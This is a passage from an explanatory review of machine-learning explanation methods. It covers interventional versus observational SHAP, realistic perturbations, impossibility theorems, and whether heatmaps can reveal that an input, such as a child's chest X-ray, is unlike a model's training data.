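But the interventional version can distinguish the model that uses age from the one that uses height, which the observational version can't do. The difference would matter for an adult with dwarfism, for whom one model predicts a risk of 0.6 and the other 0.2. Freiesleben and König concede that queries away from the data are useful for debugging and robustness checks, but they think most users want to know how a model behaves where it is at least supposed to be competent.

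An explanation has to be true to the model if a developer wants to know which features the model's formula uses, or what the model would output if one value changed alone. It should be true to the data if a researcher wants to know which features carry information about the outcome among real cases. Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the application, and they illustrate both cases.

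For the first, they trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a lending site, to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by their attributions and replaced up to ten of them, one at a time, with the average value. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. This is expected because, for a linear model, the interventional attribution of feature $i$ is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, where $\beta_i$ is the feature's coefficient and $\mu_i$ its average, and this is exactly how much the model's score changes when the feature moves to its average. A linear model also follows the same straight line everywhere, so the experiment doesn't test the erratic extrapolation that Freiesleben and König worry about.

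Chen and colleagues used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Observational attributions spread the credit across the group and recovered more of the 40 genes. But estimating the quantities needed for these attributions took six hours, and a different linear model that spreads credit by itself worked about as well and took seconds to fit.

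Spreading credit among correlated features can give importance to a feature the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from survey data on 25,535 people, without using body mass index. The observational version still gave body mass index some importance, because it correlates with features such as waist circumference. This could help an auditor who suspects that a model relies on a stand-in for a forbidden feature, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know which features the model uses.

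Interventional Shapley values can also mislead an auditor, because they depend on the model's outputs for unnatural inputs. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) illustrates that these outputs need not match the model's behaviour on real inputs.

### Keeping the altered copies realistic

One repair keeps the unnatural samples but reduces their influence. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, measure how similar each altered image is to the nearest class, using features from a trained network. If this similarity is $h$, the sample's inlier score is

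$$s = \frac{h - h_{\text{grey}}}{h_{\text{original}} - h_{\text{grey}}}$$

with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. They multiply the model's probability for each sample by this score before computing the explanation. A fully greyed-out image scores 0 and the original scores 1. The original scores 1 even if it is itself unlike the training data, so the child's X-ray would count as perfectly familiar. The method corrects for samples that are stranger than the input, but it can't reveal that the input is strange.

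Other repairs generate more realistic samples. For tabular data, Borgonovo and colleagues convert every feature to a bell-curve scale, predict each feature from the others, and shuffle only the prediction errors. They prove that the new records follow the original distribution if the features depend on each other in a particular way, known as a Gaussian copula. For Integrated Gradients, *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) replaces the straight path with one that follows a learned model of realistic images, and reports less noisy maps.

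POMELO does something similar for LIME. One version uses a normalizing flow that other researchers had already trained. The flow is a network that converts an image into a list of numbers and can convert the list back exactly. To make an altered copy, this version moves the original's list part of the way towards a random one and converts the result back into a portrait. A second version uses a diffusion model, which Ademi and colleagues trained on the same collection of portraits as the classifier. It makes an altered copy by adding noise to the original and then removing it with some randomness. Both versions may change the whole face, so POMELO scores each patch's similarity to the original from 0 to 1, rather than marking the patch as present or missing, and fits LIME's linear model to those scores.

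To check whether the copies were realistic, Ademi and colleagues measured how far their features lay from those of the training portraits, allowing for the normal spread of each class. Lower scores mean more familiar images:

| Images | Score |
|---|---|
| POMELO copies, normalizing flow | 398 |
| Real portraits not used for training | 413 |
| POMELO copies, diffusion model | 415 |
| LIME copies, patches in their average colour | 423 |
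| LIME copies, patches blurred | 496 |
| LIME copies, patches grey | 611 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles | 640 |
| LIME copies, patches black | 717 |
| Random noise | 1,388 |

By this measure, a portrait with black patches was less like the training data than a photograph of a truck. But portraits with average-colour patches, the default in LIME's public code, scored only slightly worse than real portraits, so the problem may be much smaller for some fills than for others. Like other distances in a learned feature space, the score can miss differences.

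It is harder to show that realistic samples give better explanations. POMELO's highlighted areas overlapped more with outlines people had drawn, but Ademi and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap doesn't measure how well an explanation captures the model's decision process. They also deleted pixels in order of importance and recorded how quickly the predicted probability fell. Each method did best when the test filled in the deleted pixels the same way the method did, so they hesitated to draw firm conclusions.

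### What realism costs

POMELO needs the model's training data or similar data, whereas LIME's image version needs only the model. Generating 1,000 samples took about 5 seconds with the flow model and 35 with the diffusion model, compared with 2 for ordinary LIME. Qiu and colleagues also point out that a generated picture may look plausible and still lie outside the true distribution.

POMELO also has the same ambiguity as observational SHAP. Ademi and colleagues imagine a dataset in which every blond celebrity has blue eyes. The generator would always change hair and eyes together, so the explanation would highlight both. They present this as a way to discover accidental correlations in the data, which is reasonable, but the explanation could highlight the eyes even if the classifier ignored them.

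For unfamiliar inputs, the main drawback of confining an explainer to realistic inputs is that the explainer can't distinguish models that differ only on unrealistic ones. In the toddler example, the observational explanation was identical for all three models, although they gave a short adult risks of 0.6, 0.2 and 0. Such an explainer gives a cleaner account of the model's ordinary behaviour, but a user with a strange input needs to know how the model behaves away from the data.

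The generator may also fail on a strange input. Ademi and colleagues write that their samplers might produce unrealistic copies of an unfamiliar original, and they leave such cases to future work. For the four-year-old's X-ray, a generator trained on adults might produce images with partly adult anatomy. LIME would then describe how the classifier responds to those images, and the explanation could look more ordinary than it should for such an unusual input.

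### Switching off activations instead of painting over pixels

Chanchal and colleagues avoid having to choose a fill for the masked region. Their method, ConvAD, runs a convolutional network on the original image and zeroes the feature-map values that come from that region. It repeats this at several points in the network so that the masked region has little influence on later layers. If nothing is masked, the modified network provably gives the same output as the original.

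The difficulty is at the edge of the mask, where a filter covers both masked and visible positions. ConvAD calculates the share of these positions that are visible and keeps the filter's output if that share exceeds a threshold $\tau$. If a 3 by 3 filter covers three visible positions and six masked ones, the share is one third. With $\tau = 0$, the setting in the experiments, ConvAD keeps the output, and some information from the masked region leaks through. With $\tau = 0.5$, it would remove the output and lose the information from the three visible positions.

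Chanchal and colleagues tested ConvAD on three networks, using 150 images from each of three photograph collections. For every image they found a minimal set of pixels that preserved the label, pasted it onto 100 other backgrounds and counted how often the label survived. ConvAD's sets did 30% to 40% better on average than those from other methods and transferred up to 22% better to other networks. In the ibex photograph, ConvAD's set did include part of the ibex.

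These results are encouraging, but many of the backgrounds were plain colours, which are unnatural images too. With other photographs as backgrounds, the label stayed the same only about 20% of the time, even for sets that had kept over 90% of the network's original confidence. ConvAD may also move the extrapolation inside the network. Although zeros are common in feature maps, a network that never had whole regions switched off during training may respond to this in untested ways. The method requires access to the network's internals, and so far it works only for convolutional networks.

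### When the explainer is itself trained

Some explainers are themselves trained, and then the explainer can meet unfamiliar data even if nobody alters the input. A sparse autoencoder, for example, learns a dictionary of directions in a network's internal activations. It describes each activation $h$ as a sum of a few dictionary entries, which researchers try to interpret as concepts:

$$\hat h = Wz + b$$

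The columns of $W$ are the dictionary's entries, $z$ lists how strongly each entry is active and is mostly zeros, and $b$ is a constant. Training fits all three to activations from familiar text. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) show in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* that on other text the activations may vary mainly in directions that the dictionary covers poorly.

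With a single direction, the effect is easy to calculate. If the dictionary's direction and the activation's direction differ by an angle $\theta$, the dictionary misses a share $\sin^2\theta$ of the activation's squared length. A rotation of 30 degrees loses 25% and one of 45 degrees loses half. For several directions, Lim and colleagues define a faithfulness gap $\Delta$, the distance between the space that the dictionary mainly covers and the one that the model mainly uses on the new data. If the dictionary matched the familiar data well, then

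$$\Delta \le \frac{2}{\gamma}\,\big\|M_{\text{new}} - M_{\text{familiar}}\big\|_F$$

where each $M$ is the average of $hh^\top$ over a dataset, and $\gamma$ measures how clearly the main directions stand out in the familiar data. In a small artificial network, both the gap and the dictionary's reconstruction error grew as Lim and colleagues made the inputs less familiar.

Their repair, the Geometry-Adaptive Explainer, rotates the dictionary towards the main directions of the new activations and then refits its entries, leaving $z$ unchanged. The table gives results for sparse autoencoders on prompts designed to make language models state falsehoods. Removal effect is the normalised drop in the model's output score after researchers remove the 32 most important entries, so higher is better. Reconstruction cost is the change in the model's prediction loss when the dictionary's reconstruction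 replaces the real activations, so lower is better.

| Language model | Removal effect, original dictionary | Removal effect, adapted | Reconstruction cost, original dictionary | Reconstruction cost, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1.134 | 1.303 | 0.0406 | 0.0017 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.425 | 1.885 | 0.0252 | 0.0163 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.789 | 0.794 | 0.0652 | 0.0602 |

The improvement was large for GPT-2 on reconstruction and very small for Llama, the largest of the three models. All these figures come from the unfamiliar prompts, so they measure how much the adaptation helped, which may differ from how much the shift had reduced faithfulness.

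An outdated dictionary can be misleading. Lim and colleagues examined a prompt for which GPT-2 predicts the word "American". They measured how much more the three most important dictionary entries contributed to nationality words than to unrelated words. The original dictionary gave a total of −0.55, which suggests that these entries pushed the model away from nationality words. The adapted dictionary gave +1.39, although the same entries were active with the same strengths.

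Adapting the dictionary required no labels and took under three seconds for the two smaller models and about 30 seconds for Llama. But it used about 2,048 activations from the new kind of data, so someone must already have noticed the shift and collected examples, which a doctor with one unusual X-ray would not have done.

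## What an explanation allows one to infer about the model

A doctor with one unusual X-ray has a prediction and a heatmap, but usually no access to the training data. A short argument suggests that the heatmap can't settle whether those data covered a case like this one:

1. An explanation method uses the trained model, the input and, in some cases, a set of reference data called a baseline.
2. Whether the input is unfamiliar depends on the training data.
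3. The same model could have come from training data that include such inputs or from data that don't.
4. The explanation alone therefore can't settle whether the input is unfamiliar.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) define an attribution method as a function $\Phi(f, \mu, x)$ of the model $f$, the baseline $\mu$ and the input $x$. The training data can affect the explanation only through $f$ and $\mu$, so if two datasets lead to the same model and the method uses the same baseline, the explanations for the same input are identical.

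The straight line from the earlier example shows how this can happen. Least squares fits $f(x) = x$ to its four training points, with inputs 0, 1, 9 and 10. Adding a fifth point at $(15, 15)$ leaves the line unchanged, because the line already passes through it. An input of 15 is outside the range of the first dataset and is a training example in the second, but the model's output there is 15 and its slope is 1 in both cases.

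### Methods that use reference data

Plain gradients, Grad-CAM and LIME's text and image versions fit the first premise easily, since they use no training data beyond what the model learned from it. SHAP and tabular LIME fit it less easily because they often use the training data as their reference data.

For a model with one feature, the SHAP value is the model's output minus its average output over the baseline. The table gives this value for an input of 15, with the training set as the baseline. All three training sets lie on the line $f(x) = x$, so they produce the same model.

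| Training inputs | Is 15 within their range? | Slope at 15 | SHAP value at 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 9, 10 | no | 1 | 10 |
| 0, 1, 9, 10, 15 | yes | 1 | 8 |
| −5, 0, 1, 9, 10, 15 | yes | 1 | 10 |

The SHAP value differs between the first two datasets, so changing the reference data can change the value even when the model stays the same. But the first and third datasets both give a value of 10, although only the third includes an input of 15. SHAP averages the model's outputs over the reference data, and an average doesn't show whether any reference value was close to the input. Default tabular LIME doesn't show this either. It gave inputs of 60 and 5,000 the same explanation, even though it stores the training range.

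Some explanations show part of the model's training data, though heatmaps and lists of feature weights do not. Influence functions estimate how much each training example contributed to a prediction, and the explanation lists the most influential examples. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) found that a training example frequently appears in the explanation of the model's prediction for it.

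### One model from two datasets

The second premise is true by definition if "unfamiliar" means outside the convex hull of the training data, in a region of low density, or out-of-distribution. When a shortcut fails, as with the inked mole, the failure also depends on the conditions in which the model is used.

The third premise needs more support, because a deep network is much more complicated than a straight line. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) studied a related problem in privacy law, where a person may ask a company to remove their data from a trained model and the company must then show that it has done so. The researchers asked whether anyone could verify this from the model's parameters.

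Networks usually learn in small steps. At each step, the training algorithm takes a batch of $b$ examples and moves the parameters $w$ against the average gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$, which measures the model's error:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x_i, y_i)}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The step depends only on the average gradient, so if a parameter's gradients for two examples are 2 and 4, two other examples with gradients of 1 and 5 would move that parameter by the same amount. Thudi and colleagues sampled alternative batches at random and kept the one that best reproduced the original step. They conclude that different datasets can lead to the same parameters, up to a small error per step, and that one can't prove from the model that a particular example was absent from its training.

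Such substitutes may be hard to find. Dixit (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, proves that the set of data points whose gradients closely match a target is very small, and that a random draw is extremely unlikely to produce one. The substitution is also small, because in the procedure *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes, the substitute dataset is the original minus one example. Replacing one child's X-ray with similar images is much easier than replacing every child's X-ray with adults' X-rays.

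A simpler construction needs no substitutes. Suppose a developer trains a network on adults' X-rays with a squared-error loss, then continues on children's X-rays whose labels equal the network's own outputs. The error on each of the children's images is zero, so the gradient is zero, the parameters do not change, and the final model is the same as it would be without those images. However, the labels would be correct only if the network was already right about children. If it was wrong about many of them, correctly labelled X-rays would have changed it. The third premise therefore holds as a statement about what is possible, but the two kinds of dataset need not be equally likely to produce a given model.

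### Traces of training

An explanation may carry statistical evidence about the training data if some models are more likely to result from training on data that include the input. Research on membership inference confirms that this happens. In this type of privacy attack, the attacker tries to find out whether a record was in the training set.

Shokri and colleagues tested an attack that uses only the spread of a gradient explanation. If $\phi_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$ and $\bar\phi$ is the average attribution, they compute

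$$\text{Var}(\phi) = \sum_i (\phi_i - \bar\phi)^2$$

and guess that the record was in the training set if the result is below a threshold. Training tends to push the boundaries between classes away from the training examples. Records near a boundary have more varied gradients and are more often new to the model. Half of the records in the experiments were training examples, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the attack on gradient explanations did better than that.

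The link between an explanation's spread and training-set membership depended strongly on the data. In artificial datasets with few features, there was no link. One appeared as the number of features rose, then weakened when there were so many that the model no longer learned well. Explanations that average over perturbed samples leaked less information about membership. Shokri and colleagues attribute this to the use of out-of-distribution samples, which can also make the explanations less faithful.

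*Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) reports later attacks on fine-tuned image classifiers that used attributions to identify specific training images with few false alarms. In *SoK* (2026), a review of 25 studies of privacy attacks, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday found no type of explanation that was unsafe in every setting. They also argue that studies should compare an attacker who sees the prediction and the explanation with the same attacker who sees only the prediction, and many studies don't isolate that difference. The doctor needs the same comparison, since the displayed probability may already reveal whatever the heatmap does about the training data.

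An input can also be familiar to a model without being a member of its training set. An adult X-ray that the developers held back for testing, for example, is as familiar as the training images. *DeepLeak* (2026) trains its attack with non-members from out-of-distribution data, which brings the task closer to recognising unfamiliar inputs.

The argument from the training data therefore proves that a heatmap can't establish with certainty whether an input is familiar, but heatmaps may still be useful as evidence.

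Suppose that 1% of a hospital's X-rays are of children, and that the heatmap highlights something outside the lungs for 20% of the children and 5% of the adults. Out of 10,000 X-rays, 20 children and 495 adults would have such a heatmap. Seeing one would raise the probability that the patient is a child from 1% to about 4%, so it would be weak evidence. These percentages are invented, and the true ones can only be found by experiment. Some out-of-distribution detectors already use the traces that training leaves in a network.

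### Two models that agree near the input

The gradient at an input depends only on the model's outputs in a tiny neighbourhood of that input. Two models that give the same outputs in that neighbourhood therefore have the same gradient at the input, even if they differ elsewhere.

Take the models $f(x) = x$ and $h(x) = 12 + |x - 12|$, and suppose that all the training inputs were between 0 and 10:

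| Input | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of $f$ | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 16 |
| Output of $h$ | 24 | 19 | 14 | 15 | 16 |

At 15, both models output 15 and have a slope of 1. The first model rises throughout the training range and keeps rising beyond it. The second falls throughout the training range and turns upward at 12, where it had no training data. A user who sees only the output and slope at 15 can't tell whether the model is following the pattern it learned or has reversed it.

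Grad-CAM uses feature values and gradients from a single input, so it has the same limitation. LIME samples a wider region, but it still gives the same explanation for two models that agree on the original input and all the perturbed samples, however much their outputs differ on the training data.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into a general test in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They start with all the models that a user considers possible and that give the observed prediction, then keep only those that would also produce the observed explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining set is less complex than the starting set. They measure a set's complexity by how well its members can fit random labels.

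If the user knows that the model is linear, the prediction and the gradient at one input completely determine the model. But if the model could be any differentiable function with outputs between −1 and 1, the gradient is not informative, because one can bend the function very close to the input to give it any gradient there without changing its output at the other points where one might test it.

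Gradients become informative if they are bounded and can't change too quickly. Suppose that the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance. The straight-line prediction from an input $x_0$ then has a limited error at any other point $x$:

$$\big|f(x) - f(x_0) - \nabla f(x_0)\cdot(x - x_0)\big| \ \le\ \frac{\beta}{2}\,\|x - x_0\|^2$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.05 at a distance of 1, but could be as large as 5 at a distance of 10. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose such properties of a model, or state the region within which an explanation remains stable. This would help a user judge how far the explanation extends, but not whether the region contained any training data, because a model can be smooth even far from any training data.

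Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is also uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, even though it uses the model's behaviour across the whole baseline. The SHAP values at an input depend only on the model's average output and its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with the input. Two deep enough trees can therefore have the same SHAP values at an input but different outputs at points that share no feature value with it. SHAP is informative for trees of limited depth.

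These results depend on the user assuming little about the model. Training produces only some of the functions that a network could represent, so explanations of real models may be more informative than the theorems about very broad classes of functions suggest.

### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a stronger result for SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A user who tries to work out from the attributions how the model responds to small changes in a feature may do no better than guessing.

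The theorems apply to every method with two properties. The first is completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j(f,\mu,x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\big[f(X)\big]$$

The second property is linearity. If a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature must receive the same attribution as it would if its function were the whole model. Advocates of these methods often cite both properties as advantages.

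A one-feature example shows how completeness causes the problem. Let the input be 5, and let the baseline consist of the values 0 and 10 in equal shares. Completeness then fixes the attribution as the output at 5 minus the average of the outputs at 0 and 10. All four models below have an output of 5 at the input:

| Model near 5 | Output at 0 | Output at 10 | Attribution at 5 | Slope at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
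| rising | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| falling | 10 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| rising | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| falling | 0 | 0 | 5 | −1 |

An attribution of 0 or 5 is compatible with both a rising model and a falling one. The model's behaviour at inputs of 0 and 10 determines the attribution, but the user wants to know how the model behaves near an input of 5. Bilodeau and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that for any behaviour near the input and any attribution value, there is a model that has both.

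They state the consequence as a hypothesis test. The user has two hypotheses, such as "rising" and "falling", and chooses between them after seeing the attribution. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both are worst cases over all the models that fit the hypothesis. The main theorem is

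$$\text{specificity} \ \le\ 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A user who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin is right about each model 50% of the time, which already reaches this limit. No rule does better. Suppose a user who sees an attribution of 0 answers "falling" 70% of the time. This user is right about the falling model 70% of the time and about the rising model 30% of the time. The two figures add up to 100% under any rule, because the user sees the same attribution for both models.

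The theorem's main assumptions are that the feature can vary around the input, that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood that interests the user, and that the model comes from a class flexible enough to behave one way near the input and another way elsewhere. Large enough ReLU networks meet the last condition, but linear models don't, and SHAP describes a linear model correctly.

A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. They considered the functions $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. With a suitable baseline, the sign of the attribution at $x = 1$ disagreed with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They then tested ordinary neural networks on five tabular datasets, covering wine, credit, chess, proteins and the age of abalone, and three image datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10.

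For each dataset, they trained ten networks and explained 20 test examples. One task was to say whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it. The other was to identify the features to which the output was unusually sensitive. They found the correct answers by varying one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recording the model's output.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image tests treated single pixels as features and ran LIME with small random changes to the input, so they don't measure how well the usual version of LIME identifies important patches. The tests didn't include Grad-CAM.

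The theorems cover SHAP and Integrated Gradients but not LIME, Grad-CAM or plain gradients, which lack the two properties. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always identifies whether the output is sensitive to a feature if the changes are small enough. The theorems also concern the model's behaviour near the input, not whether the input is familiar, so they don't prove that heatmaps fail to reveal extrapolation. The limited form of that conclusion rests on the argument from the training data.

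### Querying the model on the question at hand

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times to answer it. Suppose a developer wants to know whether the output changes when a feature rises by up to $\delta$. The developer picks $n$ random values in that range and checks whether the output changes at any of them.

If the model's slope is never steeper than $L$, a change of size $\varepsilon$ can't be confined to a single point. It must take up a stretch of about $\varepsilon/L$ on either side, so each random value has a chance of about $2\varepsilon/(L\delta)$ of landing there. The test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

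$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

If the maximum slope is 1, the change in the output is 0.01 and the range is 0.05, each query has a 40% chance of finding the change, and five queries find it 92% of the time. The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten pixels that might contain a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% takes about 20,000 queries.

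A developer could use this approach on the four-year-old's X-ray to test whether altering the shadow of the thymus changes the pneumonia score. That would be useful if the model had mistaken the thymus for disease. But the edited images might be unnatural, and even many queries to the model might not reveal which X-rays were in its training set.

### Similarly successful models with different heatmaps

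It can also be a mistake to infer the reasons for a model's predictions from its success. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) studied networks that predict how authentic people find AI-generated images. They used six pretrained networks and 1,367 images with ratings from 25 people. They left each network unchanged and trained a small head on top of it ten times, with different random seeds and splits of the data.

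The best models' predictions correlated with the human ratings at about 0.63, and disagreement among the raters limits any model to about 0.82. Re Depaolini and Hasson then compared heatmaps from Grad-CAM, LIME and a method that masks small squares of the image. The heatmaps changed fairly little when they retrained the head on the same network, with average correlations between repeats of 0.78 to 0.99 for Grad-CAM and 0.76 to 0.88 for LIME.

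The heatmaps agreed much less between different networks. Correlations were low to moderate for Grad-CAM maps and low for LIME maps. The masking maps were almost unrelated, except between VGG16 and VGG19, which have nearly identical designs. Heatmaps for models with similar success could therefore highlight different parts of the same image.

Some of these differences were probably real differences in what the networks had learned. If two networks use different cues, accurate heatmaps should differ. People's ratings of authenticity and image quality were closely related, and the predictions of the two VGG networks had almost no correlation (0.01 and 0.03) with the part of the authenticity ratings that quality could not explain. For EfficientNetB3, that correlation was 0.20, although the network was slightly worse than VGG16 at predicting the original ratings.

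The study is weaker evidence about the explanation methods. The networks did not compute the same function, and some predicted the ratings clearly better than others, with average correlations ranging from 0.50 to 0.63. LIME's surrogates fitted the networks only moderately, with an average $R^2$ between about 0.43 and 0.60. The heatmaps were stable within a network partly because only the head changed between repeats.

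Disagreement between models' heatmaps does not by itself show that an input is unfamiliar, because Re Depaolini and Hasson found widespread disagreement on images from the same collection as the training images. If a hospital with several chest X-ray models wanted to use disagreement to identify patients unlike the training cases, such as children, it would first have to measure how much the heatmaps differ for ordinary adult patients, and then check whether they differ more for children.

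## Experiments on explanations of inputs unlike the training data

Several research teams have computed explanations for inputs they knew were unlike the training data. The explanation maps often highlighted a new object in a picture, but they also highlighted objects that the network had trained on. In standard tests, explanations scored worse on unfamiliar images, although the model's lower confidence may account for part of the drop.

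### The same watermark after three kinds of training

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained small convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs, using 9,600 photographs. Some networks trained on photographs with a translucent logo as a watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, which made the watermark a shortcut. Others trained with the watermark on half of each, so it did not help predict the class. The rest trained on photographs without watermarks, so a watermark at test time was new.

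They tested every network on all three kinds of data. The table gives the AUC:

| Watermarks in training | Test: 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Test: 50% of each | Test: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 92.3% | 79.0% | 86.3% |
| 50% of each | 88.7% | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| None | 84.7% | 87.1% | 89.8% |

The networks in the first row clearly relied on the watermark, since their AUC fell from 92% to 79% when its link to the class disappeared. The networks in the last row did worse when watermarks appeared. These new watermarks therefore affected their predictions, so a map that highlights them isn't necessarily wrong.

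Clark and colleagues then compared five attribution methods: Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based version of SHAP, Deconvolution (a variant of plain gradients that passes only positive signals back through the network), and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, which divides the class score among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels. They explained each test photograph with and without the watermark. To score a map, they took the absolute attribution $|a_i|$ of every pixel and compared the watermark's pixels $W$ with all $D$ pixels in the image:

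$$\text{relative importance} = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i \in W} |a_i|}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} |a_i|}$$

A value of 1 means that the watermark's pixels matter as much as the average pixel. These are the averages for cat photographs with two of the methods and with an edge detector, which uses no model at all:

| Map | Test photograph | Trained with watermark tied to class | Trained with watermark unrelated to class | Trained without watermarks |
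|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | watermarked | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Integrated Gradients | clean | 1.11 | 1.03 | 1.17 |
| LRP (αβ version) | watermarked | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| LRP (αβ version) | clean | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.13 |
| Edge detector | watermarked | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Edge detector | clean | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.07 |

The watermark stood out on the maps after all three kinds of training. Its presence in the test photograph explained 45% to 67% of the variation in relative importance, depending on the method, while whether the network had trained with a useful or a useless watermark explained only 2% to 3%. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly reflect salience, or how much a structure stands out in the picture.

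The results on clean photographs support this reading. The watermark always appeared in the same place, so its absence there was evidence of a cat for a network that used the shortcut. If the maps tracked what the network had learned, that area should matter in clean photographs too, but Integrated Gradients gave it only 1.11.

The maps did, however, differ slightly when the watermark was new to the network. All five methods gave the watermark the most importance in networks that had never trained with one. When these networks were compared with those trained on a useless watermark, the kind of training explained 10% to 33% of the variation. Those percentages pool clean and watermarked photographs, so they understate the difference when a watermark was present.

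The published standard errors allow a rough estimate of how well this trace would distinguish new watermarks from those learned as shortcuts. For Integrated Gradients, the average is 2.44 for a new watermark and 1.89 for a learned one, and the standard errors imply standard deviations across cat photographs of about 0.35 and 0.24. If both groups are normally distributed, a cut-off of 2.15 would flag about 80% of the new watermarks and 14% of the learned ones. Each photograph's value is an average over five networks, so maps from a single network would separate the groups less well.

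A user with one map couldn't apply such a cut-off anyway, because they would need to know which part of the image to measure and what value a familiar watermark would have there. A different logo with sharper edges might reach 2.44 even after the network had trained on it thousands of times. When a single map highlights a watermark, the network may be relying on it as a shortcut, may have learned to discount it, or may never have trained on anything like it.

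Clark and colleagues found much the same with a change to the whole picture. They trained networks to tell animals from vehicles and, in one version, darkened half of the animal photographs and lightened half of the vehicle ones. The AUC fell from 97% to 64% when they removed the link between brightness and class. Yet four of the five methods gave the lightness values more importance in brighter pictures and less in darker ones, whether brightness in training had been informative, uninformative or standardised.

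The experiments did not include LIME or Grad-CAM, and the networks all shared one simple design. Grad-CAM might respond less to thin, sharp edges because its grid is coarse. The maps also used absolute values, which hide the direction of each contribution. In the networks trained without watermarks, the AUC was lowest when most of the dogs had one, which suggests that the new watermark tended to push scores towards "cat". In the networks that used the shortcut, it pushed them towards "dog". A map with positive and negative values might have shown that difference.

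### Clothes explained by a network trained on digits

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) generated explanations for small pictures of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset. They explained each picture with a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, then with three networks trained respectively on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, and on ImageNet. If explanations reveal that an input comes from the wrong domain, the maps from these three networks should look different from the Fashion-MNIST network's map.

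They compared the maps in two ways over 190 pictures. SSIM, the similarity measure from the randomisation tests, is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated noise. Rank correlation measures whether two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance, with 0 meaning no relation. The table shows how closely the maps from each wrong-domain network matched those from the clothing network:

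| Method | Digits: SSIM | Digits: rank | Birds and dogs: SSIM | Birds and dogs: rank | ImageNet: SSIM | ImageNet: rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| LIME | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

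For most methods, the maps looked moderately similar, but their pixel rankings were almost unrelated. The maps probably looked similar because each picture shows one garment on a plain background, so maps from very different networks can share its outline. Adebayo and colleagues advise caution in judging such maps by eye.

The low rank correlations show that the numbers behind the maps differed a great deal. This doesn't yet give users a warning sign, because finding the difference took a second network trained on the right domain, and anyone who had that network would use it for the prediction. Gradient maps are also noisy, so attributing the mismatch to the wrong domain would require knowing how well the rankings agree between two clothing networks that differ only in their random seeds.

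The researchers also asked 54 people, most of whom had some experience with machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. The participants saw photographs of dogs, the predicted breeds and maps from plain gradients, Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. The median rating for a normal model was 4 with plain gradients and SmoothGrad, and 3 with Integrated Gradients.

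In one condition, the photographs showed breeds that were not in the model's training data. The participants did not recommend the model, but they cited the wrong labels rather than the maps. The ratings didn't differ significantly between the three kinds of map.

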